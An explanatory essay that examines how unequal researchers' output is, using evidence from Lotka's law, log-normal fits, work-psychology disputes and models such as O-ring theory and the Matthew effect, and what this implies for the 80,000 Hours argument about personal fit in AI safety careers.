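# How unequal research productivity is, and what that means for choosing a role in AI safety

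## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Research productivity is the amount of useful work a researcher produces, which scholars usually measure by counting papers, citations, patents or prizes. It varies widely, and in many fields a small minority of researchers accounts for a large share of the total. Career advisers have concluded from this that someone who wants to do good may achieve more by excelling in a less important role than by being average in a more important one. This matters for people entering AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because its jobs require quite different strengths.

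80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems, recommends technical research, policy, information security and operations, among other paths. Researchers devise and test methods for making AI systems behave as intended and for detecting when they don't. Engineers write the software that trains AI systems, runs experiments and keeps both secure. Policy staff develop rules and standards for AI and try to get governments and companies to adopt them. Operations staff hire people, manage money and projects, and keep organisations running.

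### The case for fit

80,000 Hours makes the current form of the argument in *How to find the right career for you*, a chapter of its career guide. A person's expected impact in a job is the job's average impact multiplied by personal fit, which is roughly how good the person would be at it. People differ greatly in performance. 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in several fields in which the top 10% made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. Luck explains some of the gap, but skill almost certainly explains some too, so a better-fitting job raises a person's chance of being among the most productive. 80,000 Hours concludes that nobody should take a high-impact job they would be bad at, and that a person unsure which of several promising options is best should usually pick the one that suits them.

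An older article, 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, which the organisation stopped updating in 2023, has the multiplication as an equation:

total impact = (average impact of option) × (personal fit)

It also gives an example. Suppose someone expects to be average in option A and in the top 30% in option B, and that the top 30% produce twice the average. Option B could then be the better choice even if option A is up to twice as impactful on average. The older article limits this advice by saying that people should first identify some high-impact paths and only then choose among them by fit, so the usual trade-off is between a first-tier and a second-tier option. It allows exceptions, such as a fashion model who used her following to promote nuclear energy.

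Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a fuller case in a January 2014 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit*. In his model, most impact comes from extreme successes, which usually come from people who are the best at what they do, because they see opportunities that others in their field miss. One of his examples was the agricultural researcher Norman Borlaug. Karnofsky thought that few people would have named agricultural research as the most important cause beforehand, and that Borlaug made it a bigger cause than anyone expected.

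Karnofsky also thought that fit is easier to learn about than importance, because people get regular feedback on whether they are good at their job. Skills remain useful when someone changes causes, so a great salesperson at a tobacco company can become a charity fundraiser at any time. But someone who chose the right cause and the wrong kind of work will struggle to become great at a different kind ten years later.

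In a 2021 interview, which 80,000 Hours republished in *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), Karnofsky framed the argument as a question of whether a person can know enough about the available paths for the predictable differences between them to exceed the differences in how good that person will be at each. He answered "Usually not," then softened this to say that the two sets of differences are at least "quite competitive".

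In that comparison, Karnofsky counts only the predictable part of the differences between paths, but all of the differences in performance, including the part that nobody could forecast. A person choosing a job can act only on forecasts, so the comparison should include only the predictable part of both. Figures on unequal output also compare different people in the same role, so they don't show how much one person's performance would vary between roles. If the qualities that make someone an excellent researcher would also make them an excellent policy adviser, they are a good fit for both jobs, and the choice depends on which job is more important. Karnofsky's interviewer made a similar point in 2014, observing that the best-established predictors of success, such as intelligence and conscientiousness, apply to most jobs. Karnofsky replied that general traits are probably just easier to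 study.

He said in 2021 that justified empirical beliefs about career choice are hard to come by, and that he mostly looks at people who are doing great things and asks how they got there. This method leaves out everyone who followed the same path but didn't do great things.

### Fit compared with whom?

Personal fit has two definitions. The current guide from 80,000 Hours compares a person with "the typical person in the field". The older article defines it as the person's long-term productivity in the job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. The wiki entry *Personal fit* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the same ratio.

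The choice of comparison can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a laboratory hires one researcher from a strong pool, and the successful candidate is 3 times as productive as the typical working researcher, while the runner-up would have been 2.5 times as productive. The candidate's fit is 3 when compared with the typical researcher but only 1.2 when compared with the runner-up. The laboratory gains half of a typical researcher's output by getting its first choice, and the runner-up does something useful elsewhere. It is clearer to use "personal fit" for the comparison with the typical researcher and "replaceability" for how close the next-best candidate would come. 80,000 Hours notes that a person in the top 30% is also harder to replace, which can increase the difference they make.

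Karnofsky uses the term in yet another way, to mean roughly a path that could realistically end in "superstardom" after years of hard work, rather than a job that a person does well today. Where output is extremely unequal, this is nearly the same as expected performance because rare successes make up most of the expected value, but the two differ in more ordinary jobs.

According to the forum entry, when people coordinate, the best role for each person also depends on what the others can do. Suppose one person is the best available at both research and operations, and a colleague is nearly as good at research but very bad at operations. The group does better if the first person takes operations, even though they may be a better fit for research.

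### Median, percentile and log spread

The median person in a group is the one in the middle, with half the others producing more and half producing less. The mean is the group's total output divided by the number of people. If five researchers write 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 papers, the median is 3 and the mean is 10, so four of the five fall below the mean. A person at the 90th percentile produces more than 90% of the group.

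Heights roughly follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, in which most people are near the middle and very few are far from it. The standard deviation measures how wide the curve is, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the middle. A person's standard score, z, is how many standard deviations they are above or below the middle. The median person has a z of 0, someone at the 90th percentile has 1.28, and someone at the 99th has 2.33.

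Research output is usually more skewed than height. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, so each equal step along the curve multiplies output by the same number, whereas in an ordinary bell curve each step adds the same amount. Such distributions arise when many factors multiply together. The log spread, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output. Moving up one standard deviation multiplies output by about 2.7 if σ is 1, and by about 1.35 if σ is 0.3.

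Two formulas follow. A person at standard score z produces

exp(σz) times the median,

where exp is the exponential function, the inverse of the natural logarithm. The top fraction q of people hold

Φ(σ − z(1−q)) of the total.

Here z(1−q) is the standard score above which the top fraction q lies, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The second formula works because weighting each person by output moves the bell curve σ standard deviations to the right without changing its shape. For the top 1% with σ = 1, x is 1 − 2.33 = −1.33. About 9% of a bell curve lies below −1.33, so the top 1% of people produce about 9% of the total.

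| Log spread σ | Output at the 90th percentile (median = 1) | Share of total from the top 1% | Share of total from the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.4% | 22% |
| 0.85 | 3.0 | 7.0% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 3.6 | 9.2% | 39% |
| 1.3 | 5.3 | 15% | 51% |

The formulas show how unequal output must be for the career argument to work. In the worked example, the top 30% produce twice the average, which requires a σ of about 0.78. With a σ of 0.3, they would produce only about 1.4 times the average, and option B would be worse than any option more than 1.4 times as important. The study in the career guide implies larger values of σ. It found that the top tenth produced half the output, which fits a σ of about 1.3, and that the bottom half produced 15%, which fits a σ of about 1.0. These estimates differ because real data rarely follow a log-normal distribution exactly.

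80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* makes a stronger claim, suggesting that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make a person's expected output several times higher. With σ = 1, moving to the 90th percentile multiplies output by about 1.6, and moving to the 95th multiplies it by about 2.2. Even for the move to the 95th to triple output, σ would have to be nearly 1.4, which is higher than any value in the table.

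"Average" could also refer to either the mean or the median. With σ = 1, the mean is 1.65 times the median, so a person who produces the mean amount is at about the 69th percentile.

Some writers instead describe output with a power law, in which the number of people above a given level falls as a fixed power of that level. With a power of 2, each doubling of the level leaves a quarter as many people above it. A log-normal's tail eventually thins faster than this. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021), a review of research on unequal performance, explains that the two are hard to tell apart. It cites a re-analysis of 24 data sets that earlier papers had described as power laws. The re-analysis ruled out a power law in 7 cases, and in 16 of the remaining 17 some other distribution fitted about as well.

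Small errors in fitting a curve can greatly change estimates at the extremes. Daniel and Todd describe an analysis of time on the *New York Times* bestseller list in which two standard software packages estimated slightly different power-law exponents from the same data. One estimate implied that the top 1% of authors accounted for 71% of the total time on the list, and the other implied 46%. In its summary of the review, 80,000 Hours judged that log-normals usually fit better than power laws, if either does. But neither curve can reliably predict the output of a one-in-a-million researcher whom nobody has yet observed.

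### Why "heavy-tailed" is a matter of degree

Daniel and Todd illustrate a heavy tail with people entering a room one by one. Each new tallest person will probably be only a little taller than the last, because height has a light tail. Wealth has a heavy tail, so each new richest person may be far richer than the last, and the first billionaire may own more than everyone else in the room combined.

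The mathematical definition is less helpful because it includes every log-normal, however small its σ. Under this definition, a distribution is heavy-tailed if, beyond some point, the average amount by which people exceed a cut-off keeps growing as the cut-off rises. A commenter on the review objected to the common inference that output must be log-normal because many factors multiply, and that the top 1% must therefore produce at least a few percent of the total. A log-normal with a σ of 0.1 is practically indistinguishable from a bell curve, and its top 1% produce about 1.3% of the total, compared with 1% if everyone were equal. If output is the product of two bell-shaped traits, each spread about as widely as IQ scores, the top 1% produce about 1.6%.

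The authors agreed with the commenter on the mathematics. Their review already advised readers not to treat "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property and to ask what share the top 1% or 10% hold. The commenter would still have dropped the term, while the authors wanted to keep it. The commenter has the stronger argument about the risk of confusion, because the term is such a poor guide to how large the top share is. In the review's own figures, the top 1% of scientists with long careers write 4.0% of papers, which counts as "heavy-tailed", while a bell curve fitted to jobs such as cook gives the top 1% a share of 3.7%.

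Shares also depend on who is in the group. The richest fifth of American billionaires hold about 88% of all American billionaires' wealth, but a far smaller share of all Americans' wealth. Similarly, a figure for established scientists does not apply to everyone who has ever written a paper.

### Output, reception and forecasts

Many measures of performance reflect how work was received, as well as how much of it there was and how good it was. The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times longer than the median bestselling author. A commenter on the post by Daniel and Todd doubted that such authors are 25 times more talented, since slightly better writing and marketing can win an author most of the market. Another asked whether a funder should pay vastly more for the most-cited scientist when the next-best scientist's work is probably not much worse.

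Daniel and Todd use "performance" loosely, to include results beyond a person's control, and someone who wants to improve the world has reason to care about those results too. But a paper can gain citations simply because it already has many, and 80,000 Hours accepts that citations may be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not. A paper's citation count is therefore weak evidence of how much the world would have lost without its author.

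Past differences can also be large when predicted differences are small. A lottery makes a few people rich, even though every ticket had the same chance of winning. If luck produces most of the extreme results in research, knowing that some researchers far outproduce others doesn't help a newcomer much in choosing a job. But if output depends on many abilities multiplied together, and an adviser can measure several of them in advance, predicted output will be unequal too. Daniel and Todd's best guess is that predicted output is still heavy-tailed in complex work, and the clearest evidence for this comes from science. The review left them a little less confident of this than before.

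80,000 Hours stresses that such forecasts are hard. Its career guide reports that structured interviews, the best of the hiring methods it lists, have a correlation of only 0.42 with later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The older article argues that even slightly predictable differences can still matter a great deal when the best performers produce many times more than the rest.

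## How unequal is the output of researchers?

Scholars have counted researchers' papers since at least 1926, when the statistician Alfred Lotka counted those listed in *Chemical Abstracts*, a digest of chemistry research, from 1907 to 1916. He included the 6,891 people whose surnames began with A or B, and made a similar count for physicists from a set of historical tables. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) reports that Lotka found the number of people who make n contributions to be about 1/n² of the number who make one, and that about 60% of people make only one. This rule, now called Lotka's law, is a power law with an exponent of 2.

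For every 100 authors with one paper, the law implies 25 with two papers (100/4), 11 with three (100/9) and 1 with ten (100/100).

| Papers per author | Number of authors | Papers they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 |
| 4 | 6 | 25 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 85 |
| Total | 155 | 293 |

The 13 authors with five or more papers make up 8% of this group and wrote 29% of its papers.

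The table's cutoff at ten papers is arbitrary. Under the exact law, authors with n papers write 100/n papers between them, and the total across all authors grows without limit as the maximum n rises. The share of papers written by the top 1% therefore depends on that maximum, which the law does not specify. The most prolific chemist in Lotka's sample wrote 346 papers, about 1.5% of the total.

Zener (1970) replotted the chemistry data in *Statistical Theories of Success*. The counts for one to six papers lay almost exactly on a power law with an exponent of 1.89, but the sample had fewer very prolific authors than that power law implied. A log-normal curve also fit low and moderate output but predicted too many very prolific authors.

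### Laboratory staff and the log-normal

Lotka could count only people who had published something. In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, counted papers by the staff of large research laboratories, including those who had published nothing. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) reproduces some of his data. At Los Alamos, 161 men wrote 258 papers in four years, an average of 1.6 each. More than a third of them wrote none, and a small fraction wrote a large part of the total. Shockley also had figures for 100 men at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and there he gave each author of a two-author paper half the credit.

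Shockley concluded that output followed a log-normal distribution, which he attributed to the many hurdles a scientist must clear to publish a paper. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of *The Science of Science*, gives this history. It also shows a log-normal fitted to the 1969–2004 output of more than 3 million authors in INSPECT, a database of scientific and technical literature.

A log-normal distribution can't include people with zero papers, because zero has no logarithm. A σ estimated from publication counts therefore leaves out people like the third of the Los Alamos staff who published nothing, so it understates how unequal the whole staff's output was.

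A much more recent test favours the log-normal for established researchers. In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) counted the articles of 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship. A log-normal with a σ of 0.75 fitted the counts better than a power law or any other curve they tried. When they drew 10,000 artificial samples from the fitted curve, the real data lay about as close to the curve as a typical artificial sample did. On this curve, the median researcher has 68 articles, someone at the 90th percentile has 2.6 times as many, and the top 1% write 5.7% of the total.

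This result is compatible with Lotka's because the two samples contain mostly different kinds of researchers. In Lotka's chemistry data, 58% of authors had only one paper. Frota and colleagues included only people with at least ten articles and at least ten years between their first and last, and the fellowship rewards sustained output. A power law can therefore fit occasional authors even if a log-normal fits professional researchers.

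### What share do the most productive hold?

Daniel and Todd's review puts the top 1%'s share of scientists' papers at 4.0%. They took that figure from a log-normal curve, with a σ of about 0.57, that Roberta Sinatra and colleagues fitted in 2016 to data from the *Physical Review* journals. On the same curve, the top 10% write 24% of the papers. Sinatra's group included only the 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, written at least ten papers and produced at least one every five years.

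Citations are more unequal than papers, since a career total reflects both how many papers someone writes and how often each is cited. Among the same physicists, the top 1% receive 7.2% of citations and the top 10% receive 34%, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.85. Daniel and Todd obtained these shares by simulating 100 groups of a million scientists from Sinatra's model, which treats a paper's citations as a personal factor multiplied by luck. Simulating such large groups reduces the effect of chance, which matters because the real top 1% contains only 29 people. But Sinatra's group did not test the log-normal against other skewed curves, so estimates for groups smaller than the top 1% are less certain.

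The shares are far larger in data on papers that *Nature* published between 1958 and 2008. Dividing each paper's citations among its coauthors gives the top 1% of scientists 26% of the credit and the top 10% of scientists 51%. Dividing the papers themselves gives the top 1% a share of 14%. All three figures come from power laws that cover only the upper part of the data. The citation curve leaves out scientists whose credit is below roughly the average, and the paper curve leaves out everyone with less than the equivalent of one solo paper in *Nature*, which removes about 92% of the data. A log-normal would need a σ of about 1.7 to give the top 1% a share of 26%, but that σ isn't a suitable estimate for scientists in general, because it describes credit in one journal among people who already did well there.

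Daniel and Todd compare these shares with output in ordinary jobs, using a 1990 meta-analysis by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch. They report that the top 1% of applicants produce 3.0% of output in low-complexity jobs such as mail carrier and 3.7% in medium-complexity jobs such as cook. Both figures appear to be twice as large as they should be. In the meta-analysis, the standard deviation of output is 19% of the mean in low-complexity jobs and 32% in medium-complexity ones. If output follows a bell curve, the top 1% of people average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so they would produce about 1.5 and 1.8 times the mean, or 1.5% and 1.8% of the total. The percentiles in the meta-analysis also support the lower figures. Even the best cook in 10,000 produces only 2.2 times the median, so the top 1% of cooks cannot average 3.7 times the mean.

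After the correction, the top 1% of scientists have more than twice the share that the top 1% of cooks have, whereas the two shares were nearly equal in the review.

Professional jobs are closer to science in how unequal output is. In high-complexity work such as law and medicine, the standard deviation of output is about 48% of the mean. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch found that output in these jobs did not follow a bell curve, and Daniel and Todd declined to guess its shape. If it is log-normal, σ is about 0.45 and the top 1% of workers produce 3.0% of the total, not far below the share of papers produced by the top 1% of physicists.

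### What researchers believe about their own productivity

Counts of papers and citations depend on what journals accept and what colleagues read. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimated productivity without counting output, reasoning that people who can do more with a resource will pay more for it.

In the simplest example, a producer turns each unit of some input into α units of output and sells each unit of output at a price p. Someone offers the producer one extra unit of input from outside the usual market. The offer doesn't change how much input the producer wants to buy in the usual market, so the extra unit adds exactly p × α to revenue, and that is the most the producer will pay for it. Dividing that payment by p gives α, so an economist can calculate α without observing the producer's output. If output sells for $10 a unit,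 a producer who would pay up to $50 has an α of 5, and one who would pay up to $20 has an α of 2.

Professors' research isn't sold by the unit, so Bertolotti and colleagues built a model in which researchers value their salary, their scientific output and their free time. They used a survey of research-active professors in all major fields at about 150 American institutions. The survey asked how much salary people would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. The model combines these answers with each professor's actual salary, funding and use of time to estimate how much output they expect to produce with a given amount of funding and time. It allows for some research needing more money and some needing more hours.

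Within major fields, professors at the 90th percentile had about 52 times the estimated productivity of those at the 10th. In narrower fields, and after controls for other differences between people, the ratio was about 29. These ratios convert to σ if productivity is log-normal. The 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median and the 10th is 1.28 below it, so

90–10 ratio = exp(2.56σ), and σ = ln(ratio) / 2.56.

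A ratio of 52 gives a σ of about 1.5, and a ratio of 29 gives about 1.3. The σ of 0.85 from physicists' citations implies a ratio of only about 9. The conversion is approximate because Bertolotti and colleagues found that the top of their distribution resembles a power law.

They describe their results as plausible upper bounds. The survey used hypothetical choices to measure what professors expected to produce, and people can misjudge both their own ability and what they would really pay. Such errors widen the measured spread. If the true σ were 0.85, independent errors that typically put people's estimates off by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction would raise the measured σ to 1.3. The method also can't separate a researcher's ability from advantages built up over a career, such as a good laboratory.

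On the other hand, the estimates rise with publications, citations and grants, and they are about as widely spread as those measures are among the same professors. This suggests that error doesn't explain the whole gap. Part of it probably arises because the survey covered research-active professors in general, while Sinatra's group kept only physicists with long, steady publishing records.

The estimates also describe productivity with funding and time held equal, not total output. Bertolotti and colleagues attribute only about half of the variance in professors' output to productivity. They calculate that dividing existing funding and time better among researchers could raise total output by about 160%, but that figure relies on the same wide spread and is an upper bound too.

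| What the estimate measures | Population | Source | Top 1% share | Approximate σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in medium-complexity jobs | Job applicants | Daniel and Todd, corrected | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Output in high-complexity jobs | Job applicants | Daniel and Todd | 3.0%* | 0.45* |
| Career papers | Physicists with long careers | Daniel and Todd | 4.0% | 0.57 |
| Career papers | Brazilian research fellows | Frota and colleagues | 5.7% | 0.75 |
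| Career citations | Physicists with long careers | Daniel and Todd | 7.2% | 0.85 |
| Believed productivity, after controls | American professors | Bertolotti and colleagues | 15%* | 1.3* |
| Believed productivity, within major fields | American professors | Bertolotti and colleagues | 20%* | 1.5* |

\* If the distribution is log-normal.

The best-supported values of σ for people who stay in research are between about 0.6 and 0.85. A σ of 1.3 is reasonable as a high estimate, but too high to use as the standard one. A researcher at the 90th percentile produces 2.2 times as much as the median researcher if σ is 0.6, and 5.3 times as much if it is 1.3.

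### The dispute in work psychology

Many psychologists who study work long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve, and some treated ratings that did not fit one as a sign of biased managers. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) challenged this assumption in *The Best and the Rest*. Using 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, they concluded that individual performance follows a power law.

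Their largest study covered 490,185 researchers in 54 fields. For each field they picked the five journals with the highest impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's articles. They then counted each researcher's articles in those journals from January 2000 to June 2009. The power law fitted better than the bell curve in all 54 fields. If the counts in agriculture followed a bell curve, about 35 of the 25,006 researchers would have ten or more articles, but 460 did.

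O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only a bell curve and a power law, so their result is good evidence against the bell curve but weak evidence for the power law. The bell curve was bound to fit such data badly. For example, agricultural researchers averaged 1.9 articles with a standard deviation of 2.5, and a bell curve with those values gives 23% of them fewer than zero articles. The sample also leaves out anyone who published nothing in the chosen journals, so a researcher with 30 papers elsewhere would not appear in it.

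In *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014), Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied that the extreme skew may have come from the measures. They set out seven conditions that a measure must meet before anyone can use it to infer how job performance is distributed, including that it reflects behaviour and combines many behaviours. An Oscar nomination, which O'Boyle and Aguinis counted as performance, depends on other people's votes as well as on what an actor does. But O'Boyle and Aguinis avoided the usual alternative, ratings by supervisors, because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve, or adjust the ratings afterwards to fit one.

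In basketball, how unequal players look depends on the measure. O'Boyle and Aguinis included the career points of 3,932 players in the NBA, the American professional league, as evidence that performance is skewed. Daniel and Todd, using data from Beck and colleagues, list points per minute on court among their examples of thin-tailed performance. A career total multiplies a player's scoring rate by minutes per game and years in the league, and coaches give the best scorers more of both. Researchers' career paper counts could likewise be more skewed than their papers per year of full-time research. Totals are better for judging how much someone contributed, and rates for comparing how much two people would get done with the same time and support.

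Aguinis later helped to revise the power-law claim. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven curves, including the log-normal, on 229 samples. A curve with an exponential tail, which is skewed but thins out much faster at the top than a power law does, best described 75% of the samples. Daniel and Todd give little weight to this whole line of research because they doubt its statistical methods.

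For most career decisions, it makes little difference whether research output follows an exponential, log-normal or power-law distribution. The top 10% of researchers produce 33% of output under both an exponential distribution and a log-normal with a σ of 0.85, while the top 1% produce 5.6% under the exponential and 7.0% under the log-normal. Daniel and Todd also report a power law fitted to mathematicians with at least 133 papers, which gives the top 1% a 4.0% share of papers, the same as the log-normal for physicists. These two curves differ only further up the distribution, where the top 0.01% account for 0.16% of the mathematicians' papers and 0.08% of the physicists'.

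### What to count, and whom

Even counting papers requires a choice about credit, because most papers have several authors. An analyst can give each author full credit or divide it among them. Full credit raises the totals of people in large teams. *Productivity of a Scientist* notes that laboratory technicians in some fields have their names on more than a hundred papers, though they rarely get credit for the ideas. Kwiek (2026), in *Nonlinear Journal Prestige Normalized Productivity (JPNP)*, cites a review that found 32 counting methods introduced since 1981. Kwiek concludes that no choice among them is neutral, since each produces different scores and rankings.

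Kwiek's index shows how a formula can create inequality. It ranks journals from 0 to 1 within their field, raises the rank to the power of 2.5, and multiplies the result by the author's share of the paper. Suppose two researchers each write ten solo papers, one in journals ranked 0.9 and the other in journals ranked 0.5. They are equal by a simple count, but the index gives the first researcher 4.3 times the score of the second. Without the power, the ratio would be 1.8. Kwiek chose the power to separate researchers near the top more sharply, so the index isn't evidence that their contributions differ that much.

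Combining fields also exaggerates the differences between researchers. Average publications per faculty member in American doctoral programmes over five years ranged from 1.2 in history to 10.5 in chemistry. Among the Brazilian fellows, the median was 126 articles in health sciences and 36 in linguistics, literature and the arts. The σ of 0.75 for all the fellows together therefore partly reflects different publishing customs between fields, and the spread within a typical field is probably smaller.

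Selection also affects how unequal output is within a group, though the direction is hard to predict. Daniel and Todd suggest that output tends to be more heavy-tailed in more elite groups, and compare *Nature* authors with authors in less prestigious journals. Selecting the most productive researchers would not produce this pattern by itself if output followed a power law or a log-normal distribution. Under a power law, dropping the least productive researchers doesn't change the share of output produced by the top 1% of those who remain. Under a log-normal distribution with a σ of 0.85, dropping everyone below the median reduces the top 1%'s share from 7.0% to 5.3%. The larger shares in *Nature* may reflect real differences in how elite careers develop, but they could also come from the choice of journal, the division of credit among coauthors or the use of a power law.

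The gaps are widest when analysts include everyone who has ever published. *Productivity of a Scientist* cites a study of more than 15 million scientists between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% of them published at least one paper every year, but this group produced 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. Many of the others published little because they spent only a few years in research, so a doctoral student who writes one paper and then becomes an excellent engineer counts as a very unproductive scientist.

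## Why do small differences in skill become large differences in output?

Researchers differ far more in output than people do at most single tasks. *Productivity of a Scientist* gives the example of the men's 100-metre final at the 2016 Olympics, where Usain Bolt finished in 9.81 seconds and the bronze medallist in 9.91, a gap of 1%. Olympic finalists are highly selected, but even among healthy adults a slow runner rarely takes three times as long as a fast one. In Lotka's chemistry data, most authors wrote one paper and the most prolific wrote 346.

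Research may need many skills that multiply together. Early success may also make later success easier, and readers and employers may give most of their attention and money to whoever is slightly ahead. Which explanation is right matters to someone choosing a job, because a top researcher can have a large lead even if the world would have lost little had they done something else.

### Skills that multiply

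Shockley, who counted the papers of laboratory staff, listed eight hurdles that a scientist must clear to publish one:

1. think of a good problem
2. make progress on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. make the changes the journal asks for

A scientist must clear all eight hurdles to publish a paper, so their rate of publication is proportional to the product of their chances of clearing each one. Suppose one scientist has a 50% chance at each hurdle and another has a 75% chance, which is 1.5 times as high. The first turns about 0.4% of attempts into papers and the second about 10%, so the second publishes about 26 (1.5⁸) times as many. If output were proportional to the sum of the eight chances, the second scientist would publish only 50% more.

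The example works only because both scientists often fail to clear a hurdle. If the typical scientist cleared each one 90% of the time, a scientist who never failed would publish only 2.3 times as much.

Multiplication also explains the log-normal shape. When many independent quantities add up, their total roughly follows a bell curve, because few people are high or low on nearly all of them. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so when many factors multiply, the logarithm of output roughly follows a bell curve.

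Multiplying a few factors together can produce nearly as much skew as multiplying many. Zener assumed that each factor was spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and found that a product of just three reproduced Shockley's counts from Los Alamos. The average person has half the maximum of each factor, so someone with the maximum of all three produces 2³ = 8 times the average, or about 13 papers in four years. In this model, the top 1% write 5.8% of the papers. Zener liked the number three because he had long told students that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, but he inferred the number from the shape of the curve and did not measure those qualities. Three factors and eight can both fit such data, so the fit is weak evidence for any particular list of factors.

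### How much each skill has to vary

Multiplication doesn't guarantee much inequality. In the forum commenter's example of two traits spread like IQ scores, the top 1% produce only 1.6% of the total. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so each trait has a log spread of about 0.15. For n independent factors that each have a log spread of s,

σ = s × √n.

Two such traits give a σ of only 0.21. The table shows how widely each factor must vary to produce a σ of 0.85, the value for physicists' citations.

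| Number of independent factors | Log spread needed in each | Advantage of someone one standard deviation above the median, per factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 63% |
| 8 | 0.30 | 35% |
| 32 | 0.15 | 16% |

Large differences in output require people to differ a great deal in each factor if there are only two or three, but fairly ordinary differences are enough if there are eight. The commenter's example is a good warning about the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that research skills vary as little as IQ scores. Test designers set the standard deviation of IQ scores at 15 by convention, so a score of 115 doesn't mean that someone is 15% better than average at anything.

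If people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others, even smaller differences in each skill can produce the same spread in output. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of eight factors, a log spread of 0.17 in each gives the same σ of 0.85.

Top researchers also don't need to excel at everything. If the eight factors are independent and each has a log spread of 0.30, only about one person in 270 million is at least 50% better than the median at all eight. But about one in 15,000 produces at least 26 times the median, nearly always through a mix of larger and smaller advantages.

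### One failed step in a team's work

Shockley considered the hurdles that one person must clear. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies similar arithmetic to people who work together. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature.

In Kremer's model, a product requires n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, after the worker does a task. Expected output is

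kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB.

Here k is the amount of capital, such as machinery, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. If ten workers each have a q of 0.95, the product keeps 60% of its value on average, compared with 90% if each has a q of 0.99. A 4% difference in skill therefore makes a 51% difference in output. Firms also give more equipment to workers who waste less of it, which widens the gap to 86% when α is one-third.

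A firm in this model can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. It also gains most from a skilled worker when the others are skilled too. Suppose a product needs two tasks, and there are two workers with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5. Pairing workers of equal skill yields 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 units of output, while two mixed pairs yield 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. Firms with good workers will therefore pay the most for another one, and the best people end up working together. This makes individual records harder to interpret, because a researcher in an excellent laboratory may owe part of their impressive output to careful colleagues.

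The model fits some kinds of research better than others. A mistake in collecting data can ruin a study even if the analysis is good. But a group looking for ideas can try ten and keep the best, so nine failures may do little harm. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are so much richer than others, models both situations. One weak link can greatly reduce output when production needs every input, but when people can easily substitute one product for another, the most productive suppliers have a disproportionate effect on the total.

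### Success that leads to more success

Two researchers of equal ability can also end up with different output. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how scientists who already have a reputation get more credit for their work than unknown ones. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have much. *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* describes one cause, which is that researchers choose what to read partly by the author's reputation, so two papers of equal merit get unequal recognition. Recognition can bring grants, collaborators and lighter teaching duties, which make the next paper easier to write.

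We can't tell from the shape of the distribution whether this is happening. If luck raises or lowers a person's output by some percentage each year, their output is also a product of many factors, so it too ends up log-normal. A better test is to follow people who started out nearly equal.

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared applicants just above and just below the funding threshold for the Veni, a Dutch grant for early-career researchers. The two groups had nearly the same review scores, so large differences in their later careers probably came from the grant itself. Over the next eight years, the winners accumulated more than twice as much research funding. Bol also says in *Inequality in science funding* (2018), a news article about the research, that narrow winners from 2000 to 2008 had a 50% greater chance of being a professor at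 the start of 2018.

Part of this gap arose because people gave up. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, winners had more resources to devote to further applications, while losers stopped competing.

Repeated luck of this size could make researchers' output very unequal. If a random half of researchers got a break that doubled their output, and this happened six times independently, σ would be 0.85 even if everyone had the same ability. But Bol and colleagues measured funding and jobs, and doubling a researcher's funding may not double their output.

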